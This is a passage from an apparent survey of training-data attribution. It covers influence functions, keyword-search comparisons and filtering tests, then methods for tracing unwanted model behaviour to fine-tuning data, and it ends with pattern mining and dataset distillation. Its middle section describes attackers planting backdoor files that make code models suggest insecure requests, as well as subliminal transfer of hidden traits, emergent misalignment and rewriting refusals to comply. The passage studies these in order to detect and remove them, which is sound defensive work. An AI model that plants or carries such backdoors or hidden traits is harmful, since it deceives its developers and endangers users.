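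Later papers summarise these results in opposite ways. Sindlinger and colleagues say the 2023 work found that surface features drive influence more than meaning does. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, cite it as finding that influential text shares fewer words with the query in larger models. The original paper supports the second summary. The first describes the 810-million-parameter model fairly, but not the 52-billion-parameter one. Sindlinger and colleagues also mention the trend towards more abstract influence when they discuss limitations.

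The top passages also depend on which layers of the network the analyst includes. When Grosse and colleagues restricted the calculation to the lowest or highest third of the layers, the top passages tended to repeat the query's words. Using the middle third gave more abstract matches. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top passage for the middle layers was about income, spending and consumer confidence and did not mention the index.

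This evidence consists mostly of selected examples that people read and interpreted. The researchers set aside passages whose influence came from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They didn't know whether that influence was real or an error. If it was real, leaving these passages out makes influential text look more meaningful than it is.

The scores also don't directly measure influence on the assistant, because the researchers computed them on pretrained models smaller than the one behind it. They show how a model could have learned to produce an answer before fine-tuning. With that reservation, the researchers interpreted the role-play results as evidence of imitation. When the assistant played a dangerous AI, the most influential passages for the largest model they studied were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

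### Sensitivity to word order

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages mentioned the office before the name. To find out whether the order mattered, Grosse and colleagues invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff and wrote many versions of it. They estimated how much each version would influence the model's probability of completing the sentence with "Zorald Pfaff".

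Rewordings stayed highly influential as long as the name came after the phrase about the presidency, but their influence fell sharply when the name came first. Deleting the phrase did not change the remaining influence, so it came from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. For an English-to-Mandarin translation query, reversing the order of the two languages in the most influential passages cut their influence by roughly a factor of ten or more in most cases.

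They suggest this happens because a transformer handles words it has read differently from words it is about to predict. Starting in the lowest layers, it builds a representation of the words already read, while the highest layers work out the details of the next word. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" changes how the lower layers represent the name, but answering the query requires the upper layers to produce the name. However, an influence function only describes small changes around the final parameters, so a model might still learn to use a fact in both directions over a full training run.

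### Procedures behind reasoning answers

A model that answers a maths question could have learned the answer from its training text or learned how to work it out. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the documents that influenced the models' answers to reasoning questions with those that influenced their answers to factual ones. They used 5 million pretraining documents and two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both.

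If a document teaches a procedure, it should help with every question that needs that procedure. To test this, the researchers correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents for each pair of questions. Scores were often positively correlated when two questions needed the same kind of calculation, even with different numbers. This correlation was strongest for slope questions on the larger model. Pairs of factual questions mostly showed no correlation. Similar wording could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the maths problems but required no reasoning. Most of these showed no correlation, although the layout of the steps explained some of the original effect.

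The top documents were also more likely to contain the answer for factual questions than for reasoning questions. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The reasoning figures were lower even though an answer counted as found when its steps appeared in separate documents. For (7 − 4) × 7, one document containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21 would be enough. The top documents for reasoning questions often explained methods instead. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line.

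Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned general procedures and did not simply retrieve answers. To check whether the answers were missing from the 5 million documents, they searched a random subset and found steps of the answer for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

The model may still have learned from these documents despite their low scores, because text that a model already fits well tends to score low. Thousands of documents containing 3 × 7 = 21 could together have taught the model this product even if none of them ranked highly. The correlations and the slope documents are better evidence for procedural learning, because they concern text that scored highly.

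Relative to the information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers. On the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the positive influence for reasoning than for factual answers, though Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise.

Code was overrepresented among the documents with the most positive influence on reasoning. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common there as in the pretraining data. Code was also overrepresented among the documents with the most negative influence, so the result doesn't by itself justify adding more code. The study covers only easy maths and a small sample of the pretraining data, and it leaves out fine-tuning.

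### Text that states a fact and text that changes an answer

Chang and colleagues tested whether the text that most influences a model's factual answer is text that states the fact. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a keyword search method from the 1990s that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 does not use the model.

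They judged the results by mean reciprocal rank and tail-patch score. Mean reciprocal rank measures how well a method finds text that states the fact. A search scores 1 if the first result states it, 1/2 if the first result to state it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The tail-patch score is the change in the probability of the correct answer after one more training step on a retrieved text, averaged over the top ten texts. The researchers searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then C4, the collection of web pages the model was trained on.

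| Texts | Wikipedia: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: change in answer's probability | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: change in answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Found by TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Labelled in advance as stating the fact | 1 by definition | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was better at finding text that states the fact, but the texts TrackStar retrieved changed the model's answer more than twice as much. They also changed it more than sentences known to state the fact did, so TrackStar's lower rank is not simply due to a failure to find the text that affects the model most.

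A text can influence a model's answer without stating the relevant fact, while one that states it may change little because the model already gives the right answer a high probability. For a query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, which was Addis Ababa, the text TrackStar ranked most influential was about a political scientist with the same first name. A link between Ethiopian names and Ethiopian cities may be enough for the model to guess correctly. For a question about a man's native language, the top text said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch likely but doesn't prove it. Of TrackStar's top ten texts from C4, 62% mentioned at least part of the answer, so many of them may simply make that answer more likely in general.

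Some results were noise. For example, the top text for the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a gaming podcast. Other results only appeared to be wrong. The model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor" and the dataset gave it as "comedian", but TrackStar found a text that called him both. TrackStar also found more text that stated the relevant fact as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training went on, though the gap with BM25 remained.

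The tail-patch score tests only how the finished model responds to more training, so it is weak evidence about which texts originally taught the model the fact. Gradient methods compute something close to this response, but without normalisation and the curvature correction, the gradient method scored only +0.04% on C4.

In a later comparison, by contrast, BM25 found texts with a larger effect than TrackStar did. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced 25 sentences it had generated. One training step on BM25's top ten texts changed the sentence's probability by 57% on average, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's top ten and 8.8% for ten random texts. But the setup was very different from that of Chang and colleagues. Berdoz and colleagues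 counted changes in either direction and left out the part of TrackStar that adjusts for what the queries have in common. They also traced whole sentences instead of short answers, which gives a keyword search more words to match. The results of Chang and colleagues thus show that the most influential texts can differ from those that state the fact, but not that influence methods always find the texts with the larger effect.

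### Testing influence on filtered training data

Judging by eye whether a high-scoring text is relevant leaves room for wishful thinking. Sindlinger and colleagues, in November 2026, instead used properties of text that they could remove from the training data. Their test had five steps:

1. Find every training sentence that has a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a mention of both halves of a fact.
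2. Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. For each question, score 5 million or so training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on an incorrect one.
5. Count how many of the top ten sentences have the property.

For reflexive pronouns, the correct version might be "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect one "The boy hurt herself". Subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the influence of the words the sentences share, such as "boy" and "hurt". The other grammatical patterns were sentences with "there" and a quantifier ("There are few cars"), questions in which only one word order works ("Which girls ran?"), and negative polarity items (words like "anymore" that usually need a negation). For facts, the property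 was that both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, were mentioned in the same sentence. The researchers used only facts whose two entities occurred together at least ten times. They ran the factual test on Wikipedia and on Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text.

The table gives the results for their largest training sets. The last column is for the best of the three influence methods they tried.

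| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Top ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | at most 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | at most 26% |

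Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the grammatical questions and close to zero on the facts. For grammar, most of the filters clearly removed something the model needed. For facts, accuracy hardly fell, and only 261 Wikipedia facts and 52 Common Corpus facts passed step 3. Apparently, either the model could also get the right answers from other text, or the filter missed many of the sentences that mention both entities.

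The sentences that influence methods found for facts fit the first explanation. On the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. For the capital of France, a sentence with one entity might mention Paris but not France. Such sentences are much more common than those with both names, and they could make "Paris" a more likely answer without teaching the model that Paris is the capital of France. The dominance of single names is also partly an artefact of normalisation, which favours very short sentences.

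BM25, scored with the same subtraction, found sentences with reflexive pronouns 100% of the time, compared with 30% for the best influence method. The subtraction made this task easy for BM25. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one score from the other favours sentences with "himself", which almost always contain a reflexive pronoun. BM25 matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else. The subtraction put it at a disadvantage on facts, because "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany" leaves only "France" to search for. BM25 improved substantially when it could use the whole correct sentence.

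Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient comparison did worst throughout. In normal use, however, these methods would have no incorrect sentence to subtract. Without one, the results were similar for facts and two of the grammatical patterns, but for reflexives and negative polarity items the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant text.

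Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and used nothing larger than GPT-2 medium, which is much smaller than current language models. Larger models might draw on more abstract evidence, which would lower these percentages without making the influence scores less accurate. Even in a small model, an influential sentence without the property isn't necessarily a mistake. For reflexives, many such sentences were like "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to the subject. Only removing such sentences from the training data would show whether they help, and this study did not do that.

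### Indirect evidence for grammar

In a study from October 2026, Dai and colleagues removed indirect evidence from the training data, meaning sentences that help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing it. For each of 15 patterns in English, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on the model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. They filtered out the sentences that contained the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) and trained a new model from scratch. The models had 67 million parameters, and the researchers repeated the experiment from five random starting points.

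For all 15 patterns and all five starting points, removing the indirect evidence for a pattern lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points but on the others by only 0.3, so the method was not just picking sentences that are useful for English in general.

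Shared vocabulary explains little of this. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest did less damage, and the influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random ones did. They matched the test sentences better in structure. Dai and colleagues measured how many of a pattern's structural conditions each sentence met, such as having a relative clause inside the subject. Across the 11 patterns that allowed this comparison, the influential sentences met these conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. One pattern requires a reflexive to agree with the main subject instead of a nearer noun, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The indirect evidence for this pattern included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause.

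The findings make the low percentages in the November study easier to interpret. At most 34% of the top 60,000 sentences for any pattern contained the pattern itself, and the median was 5.7%, yet the rest clearly mattered. Removing these sentences as a group also keeps near-duplicates from hiding each other's effects, but it does not test whether any single sentence's score is accurate.

For the five patterns that appeared in enough sentences, removing indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. The comparison is uneven because the researchers chose the indirect sentences for their high influence and the direct ones at random. The largest drops in accuracy also tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned. Accuracy on one type of question was only 31% before the removal, so the removed sentences may have supported a fragile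 tendency rather than a grammatical rule.

The label "indirect" is also sometimes applied too loosely. For a few patterns, the filter removed only sentences with words from the test set's vocabulary. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" therefore counts as indirect evidence that "those" takes a plural noun, because "products" was not in that vocabulary.

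## Tracing unwanted behaviour to its training data

When a fine-tuned model behaves badly, its developer needs to find the training examples responsible, change or remove them, and train again without losing what the model learned from the rest. The developer may start from one bad answer that a user reported, a known trait such as flattery, or a suspicion that something is wrong with the data. Some methods search the text of the examples, and others use the model's gradients or internal activations.

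### Searching the text

The most direct approach is to have a language model read the training data. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, did this for models that complete program code. In their tests, an attacker had planted a few files in the fine-tuning data so that a certain cue in a user's code made the model suggest something insecure, such as a web request that skips the certificate check. Their tool, CodeTracer, starts from one reported bad completion:

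1. GPT-4.1 writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, including variants that look different but do the same thing.
2. A code encoder, which turns code into vectors, compares the bad snippet with each function in the fine-tuning data. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the closest matches.
3. GPT-4.1 decides for each of these files whether it contains the behaviour in the description.

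The data contained 80,000 clean files and 20 planted ones (140 for one of the attacks). Across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. It also flagged 25 to 72 clean files, so most of the flagged files were clean whenever there were only 20 planted ones. The wrongly flagged files were under 0.1% of all 80,000 clean files, but roughly 5% to 15% of the clean files among the 500 that reach the third step.

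These errors do little harm when the goal is to clean a dataset. Removing the flagged files reduced the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. But the error rate is far too high to justify accusing whoever contributed a file. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the three insecure patterns are also common in ordinary code, so the number of false alarms depends on how often the clean files contain them.

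Gao and colleagues ruled out gradient-based methods because developers don't keep the gradients from training. Their comparison did not include influence functions, which compute gradients from the finished model and so don't need saved ones. CodeTracer takes about 47 seconds and costs about $0.33 per bad completion, so there is little reason to use anything more expensive when the training examples visibly contain the unwanted behaviour.

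### A concept as the query

The training examples that cause an unwanted behaviour often don't resemble it. Fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. A search for training text that resembles the bad answer could then miss the examples that caused it.

An influence function could in principle trace an unwanted trait to its training data, but Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that a single answer showing the trait is a poor query. The gradient of an answer's loss combines contributions from all its words, including those unrelated to the trait. In one of their examples, a language model fine-tuned partly on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, but the answer also mentioned identity verification,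 privacy and free speech laws. The groups of training examples that the influence function ranked highest were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

An alternative is to replace the answer's loss with a measure of the trait inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A direction v is a list of weights of the same length, and its dot product with the activations measures how strongly a concept is present. One way to get a direction is to use the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the activations whether a text has some property. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that needs no labels. It learns a large collection of directions, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and uses a few of them at a time to rebuild activations.

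In the influence formula, only the query's gradient changes:

(1/n) ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ),

where a(x) stands for the activations on a test prompt and the model's response to it. The result estimates how much the concept's activation on x would change after removal of example zᵢ, so it is negative for an example that strengthened the trait. For the revenge question, this version found groups of examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which came mostly from the bad part of the training data.

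Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets, each half good and half bad: opinions, medical advice, code and school maths. They fine-tuned a model on each, ranked the examples by influence on an "evil" direction from earlier research, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. A language model then rated how evil the new model's answers were, from 0 to 100. For the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, Concept Influence beat the ordinary influence function on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could also produce a more evil model than training on everything. For insecure code, the score was about 1 with the full dataset and roughly ten times as high with the selected subset.

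The comparison gives Concept Influence some advantage, because the evil direction contains information about the trait that the ordinary influence function lacks. But a developer who can name the trait can often build such a direction.

### Faster filters and where they fail

Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues show that two much faster methods are rough approximations of it. Both leave out the Hessian and how training on one text changes the activations on another. Projection Difference measures how much further a training response points along the concept's direction than the response the model would have given. Vector Filter measures how far the training response points along that direction, without comparing it to the model's own response.

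| Method | Needs gradients | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Yes | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Yes | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | No | 142 |
| Vector Filter | No | 57 |

Vector Filter is 20.4 times as fast as the influence function, and the gap would be wider if the timings included approximating the Hessian. However, Vector Filter ignores what the model would have said without the training. Suppose a training response scores 6 along the direction and the model's own response would have scored 5, while for another prompt the scores are 4 and 1. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher because 6 is more than 4. Projection Difference ranks the second higher because its scores differ by 3 rather than 1, so training on it would change the model more.

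Both filters were competitive when the training data resembled the behaviour under test. On bad medical advice and extreme opinions, they beat the ordinary influence function at finding the examples that made Qwen2.5 evil. On maths mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely and Projection Difference became less reliable. Maths mistakes don't resemble evil behaviour, so their activations indicate little about how training on them will change the model. The gradient-based methods degraded less under this distribution shift.

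On real data, Vector Filter did best, though it needs the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the whole dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When trained on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest, the model also scored 67 for following instructions, but its evil score was 0.8. All these evil scores are low, so the experiment tests the removal of openly toxic text from a mostly harmless dataset, a task for which a simple filter is enough.

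### Traits spread thinly across a dataset

Some traits leave no visible sign in any single training example. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a trait, such as a liking for owls, writes text unrelated to owls, and a student model trained on that text acquires the same liking. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations, accounts for the transfer. Each text may push the student only slightly in that direction, which a reader could not notice.

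Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, argues that scoring documents one by one doesn't suit behaviour that a model learns from many examples together. Such scoring also requires a query, so it cannot reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. Rosser's method instead breaks down the gradients of all the training documents into components, without a query.

GradDiff, which Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda introduced in *GhostBusters* in November 2026, also works without a description of the trait. They tested it on Phantom Transfer, a set of training data from teachers with a planted preference, and on clean versions for comparison. The details here are second-hand, from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of their post. The teacher had instructions to favour Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the UK, and a filter had removed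 overt references. GradDiff's results pointed to US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling respectively, which was close enough to suggest each preference.

Finding the responsible examples is a separate task from finding the trait. For this, the researchers used other methods to choose 1% of the poisoned responses and replaced them with their clean versions. According to Barlark, the trained model originally mentioned the favoured subject 63% of the time. The rate fell to 31% when a new method called SwapMagic chose the responses, and to 37% with MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. It fell only to 54% with a language model as judge and 61% with random choice. If these figures are right, even a thinly spread trait can depend heavily on a small share of the examples, and reading the text is a poor way to find them.

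The researchers describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test, and the methods were slow and needed a lot of computation. A developer also rarely has a clean version of every suspect response. But Rosser and colleagues agree that having a language model read the documents can work well when the behaviour is obvious in them.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for a planted trait by comparing several datasets from the same teacher model. The method trains a separate copy of one base model on each dataset and records how the parameters change. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the parameters in much the same way each time, while the effect of a genuine skill should depend on the dataset. For any direction in parameter space, the method measures how far each change goes along it, then divides the variance of these distances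 by their squared mean. Distances of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 give about 0.002, which suggests a shared trait, while 0.5, 2.5 and 3.0 give 0.29. Because the method identifies a direction of change rather than individual examples, it can help in deciding whether to trust a teacher but does not show which of its responses to remove.

### Deleting or rewriting the examples

Removing the examples a method has chosen may achieve very little. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove a range of habits from OLMo, an openly documented language model, by filtering its fine-tuning data. Most habits, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, hardly changed. This result may depend on which examples are chosen. A commenter on the post reported that taking the bold formatting out of the right examples did help, though this quick replication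 also found a different starting rate of bold text.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deleting training examples with changing the same examples in other ways. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they selected the 1,600 examples with the highest influence on abstention and the 1,600 with the lowest. They then retrained the models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts but replacing the responses. The new responses either declined to answer or agreed to comply. As a control, they made the same changes to random examples.

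Deleting the selected examples or giving them extra weight had weak, unstable effects, which were no more reliable than the effects of changing random examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting worked much better. The unmodified models abstained on 35% to 48% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting the selected responses as abstentions raised this by 7 to 21 percentage points, compared with at most 5.5 points for random responses. The models also declined more questions they should have answered. For the largest model, the share of justified abstentions fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%.

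Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the largest model's safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The unmodified model scored 84.1%.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Highest influence on refusal | Lowest influence on refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Weight doubled | 81.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
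| Responses rewritten to refuse | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Responses rewritten to comply | 41.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of those that supposedly discouraged it made the model slightly safer. Rewriting responses to comply reduced safety far more than any other change, especially when the highest-influence examples were rewritten. On another test, which disguises harmful requests, it made little difference which examples were rewritten. The score fell from 79.2% to 33.4% with the highest-influence examples and to 34.6% with random ones.

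The comparison with random examples supports the conclusion that influence scores can identify prompts where a new response has an unusually large effect. For OLMo2-1B, the scores did this better than several alternatives, including a probe and plain gradient comparison. Successful rewriting doesn't prove that the original responses caused the behaviour, because replacing 1,600 of them with abstentions also adds 1,600 examples of abstaining. An influence score doesn't show that the behaviour would disappear without a given example either, because it concerns only a small change in the weight of that example's original response.

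Deleting examples may also fail because fine-tuning brings out behaviour that the model already learned. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (2026) offers this as one hypothesis about Google's Gemini. A model may learn during pretraining what a Gemini assistant is like, and fine-tuning examples that identify it as Gemini could then bring out traits that no fine-tuning example shows. Removing examples of a trait might therefore not remove the trait, because the identity examples would remain.

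Deletion can still work when a behaviour comes from a limited set of faulty data. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studied a version of OLMo 2 that had begun to comply with certain harmful requests after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Removing the pairs that a probe flagged reduced this behaviour by 63% without harming general performance. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%.

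## Summarising a dataset by frequent patterns or a few synthetic examples

Tracing a behaviour to its training data starts from a known behaviour, but someone who has just received a dataset may only want to know what is in it. They need a summary short enough to read. Pattern mining lists combinations that recur in the data, while dataset distillation creates a few artificial examples that can replace the data in training.

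In the usual example of pattern mining, each record is a supermarket basket, the products are items, and a pattern is any set of items, such as bread and butter. Traditional methods list every pattern that occurs in at least a minimum number of records. Vreeken (2014) points out in *MDL for Pattern Mining* that a high minimum gives a few patterns that everyone already knows, while a low one gives far too many. Every subset of a record is also a pattern, so the number of patterns grows very quickly as records get longer. Mushroom, a standard test dataset, describes 8,124 mushrooms by 23 properties each. Each record therefore has over 8 million subsets, and the whole dataset contains 5.57 billion different patterns.

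*KRIMP* (Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes, 2010) presents an algorithm of the same name that scores a set of patterns as a whole instead of one pattern at a time. The best set gives the shortest two-part code, with the patterns as the model. A pattern that mostly repeats another saves few bits, so it isn't worth including.

### Krimp's code table

Krimp's model is a code table, which lists patterns and a codeword for each. The table always includes each individual item as a pattern, so it can encode any record. To encode a record, Krimp goes through the table from the longest patterns to the shortest, taking the more frequent first when two are the same length. If all of a pattern's items are still in the record, Krimp outputs the pattern's codeword and removes those items.

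Patterns therefore never overlap within a record. Suppose the table contains {bread, butter} and the less frequent {butter, milk}. A basket of bread, butter and milk becomes the codeword for {bread, butter} followed by the codeword for milk. The pattern {butter, milk} goes unused, although the basket contains both items.

A pattern's usage is the number of records that Krimp encodes with it. The pattern's code length is −log₂ of its share of the total usage of all patterns. Krimp also counts the bits needed to describe the table. For each pattern in use, it adds the length of the pattern's codeword to the bits needed to spell out its items, using the code lengths the items have when every record is encoded item by item.

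Finding the best possible table is hopeless. For a single record and only six items, there are already about 5 × 10⁸⁷ combinations of tables and orders to check. Krimp uses a greedy search instead:

1. Start with a table of single items.
2. Sort the candidate patterns by frequency, with longer patterns first in case of a tie.
3. Add the next candidate to the table, encode the records again and compute the new total.
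4. Keep the candidate if the total went down. Otherwise discard it permanently.
5. After keeping a candidate, look again at older patterns whose usage has fallen, and remove any that now cost more than they save.

The last step makes the summary much easier to read. On Accidents, a dataset of traffic accidents, it reduced the table from 4,046 patterns to 467 and slightly improved the compression.

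### Eighty baskets of bread and butter

Suppose a shop has records of 80 baskets. Of these, 60 contain bread and butter, 10 only bread and 10 only butter. Encoding the baskets item by item takes 70 codewords for bread and 70 for butter. Each item accounts for half of the codewords used, so each codeword is 1 bit long and the baskets take 140 bits. The code table has two entries, each with 1 bit to name the item and 1 bit for its codeword, so it adds 4 bits, for a total of 144.

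Krimp now tries adding {bread, butter}. The pair is used 60 times, and bread and butter alone are used 10 times each. The codeword for the pair is −log₂(60/80) = 0.415 bits long, and those for the single items are 3 bits each. The baskets take 60 × 0.415 + 20 × 3 = 84.9 bits. The table takes 2.4 bits for the pair and 4 bits for each single item, or 10.4 bits in total. The sum is 95.3 bits, well below 144, so Krimp keeps the pattern.

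With only 8 baskets in the same proportions, Krimp rejects the pair. Encoding the items separately takes 18 bits, 14 for the baskets and 4 for the table. Using the pair takes 18.9 bits, 8.5 for the baskets and 10.4 for the table. The pair adds 6.4 bits to the table regardless of the number of baskets and saves about 0.69 bits per basket, so it takes about ten baskets before the pair reduces the total.

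In the 80 baskets, people who buy bread are no more likely to buy butter. Each product is in 70 baskets, so if customers chose them independently, about 61 baskets would contain both, and 60 actually do. Krimp still saves bits because one short codeword replaces two in most baskets.

A code that recorded "yes" or "no" for each product in each basket would give a different answer. It would need 87.0 bits to encode the two products separately and 84.9 bits to encode them jointly, a saving of about 2 bits, which is less than the extra table entry would take up in Krimp. *Finding Good Itemsets by Packing Data* (2008) similarly encodes absent items as well as present ones, using decision trees, and this can reveal interactions that Krimp's encoding misses.

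### Results on real data

Vreeken and colleagues tested Krimp on 27 datasets. The table shows five of them. The last column compares the total length, including the code table, with the length when Krimp encodes every item separately.

| Dataset | Records | Candidate patterns | Patterns kept | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 5.57 billion | 442 | 20.6% |
| Adult (census records) | 48,842 | 58 million | 1,303 | 24.4% |
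| Accidents | 340,183 | 2.9 million | 467 | 55.1% |
| Wine | 178 | 2.3 million | 63 | 77.4% |
| Retail (shopping baskets) | 88,162 | 4.1 million | 6,264 | 97.7% |

A person could read the 442 patterns for Mushroom in an afternoon. The Retail summary is much less useful, since its more than 6,000 patterns together shorten the description by only 2.3%. Mampaey and Vreeken describe summaries like Krimp's as "highly detailed" and propose a lighter kind for deciding how to analyse a dataset further.

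To test whether the patterns capture anything important, Vreeken and colleagues used them to classify records. They built one code table per class and assigned each new record to the class whose table encoded it in the fewest bits. This method was right 84.5% of the time on average across 19 datasets, as often as a support vector machine, even though Krimp's search doesn't optimise for classification. They chose the best-scoring combination of tables for each dataset, which probably inflates the accuracy slightly.

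They also shuffled three of the datasets 1,000 times each, swapping items between records so that every record kept its number of items and every item its frequency, but the combinations were random. The real data always compressed better. For Nursery, a dataset about nursery school applications, the relative length was 45.5% for the real records and averaged 77.5% for the shuffled ones. But Krimp still found an average of 849 patterns in the shuffled versions, compared with 260 in the real data. The extra compression is good evidence that the dataset has structure, but a pattern's appearance in the table is not, on its own, evidence of a real association.

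The list of patterns is also far from unique. For five datasets, Vreeken and colleagues took the patterns Krimp had chosen out of the candidate set and ran it again. The relative length rose by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a completely different list described the data almost equally well. They present this as a sign of stability, which is true of the compression but not of the patterns someone would read.

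### Limits of pattern summaries

Krimp works only with items that are either present or absent, so numerical data must first be divided into ranges, and the choice of ranges affects which patterns can appear. Krimp is also unsuited to raw photographs, where the same object rarely produces the same pixel values twice.

Krimp's greedy search doesn't guarantee the best table. A later algorithm, Slim, builds candidates by merging patterns already in the table, so it doesn't need a list prepared in advance. Smets and Vreeken report that Slim compresses better than Krimp and can handle large, dense datasets, so Krimp's tables evidently don't compress the data as much as possible.

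The choice of encoding is a deeper problem because a better search can't fix it. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, notes that researchers can assign longer codes to the kinds of pattern they dislike, which exposes them to accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale". Galbrun encodes a table of nine records and six items in two ways. A code table with the patterns {A, D, E} and {B, F} shortens the description from 92.5 to 63.3 bits. Dividing the table into rectangular blocks that are mostly full or mostly empty shortens the description only from 118.2 to 113.4 bits. The same data therefore appears to have strong structure under the first encoding but very little under the second.

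### How dataset distillation works

*Secure Federated Data Distillation* (2025) describes dataset distillation as the "summarization of real data" in a few synthetic examples. A model trained on those examples should perform about as well as one trained on the real data. Wang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018.

Distillation adjusts the data instead of the model's parameters. It looks for a small synthetic set S that minimises

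L(D, θ(S)),

where θ(S) are the parameters after training on S alone and L(D, θ(S)) is the resulting model's average loss on the real data D. The original method, as Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, explain, works backwards through many training steps. For images, one round goes like this:

1. Train a network on the current synthetic images, for example ten per class.
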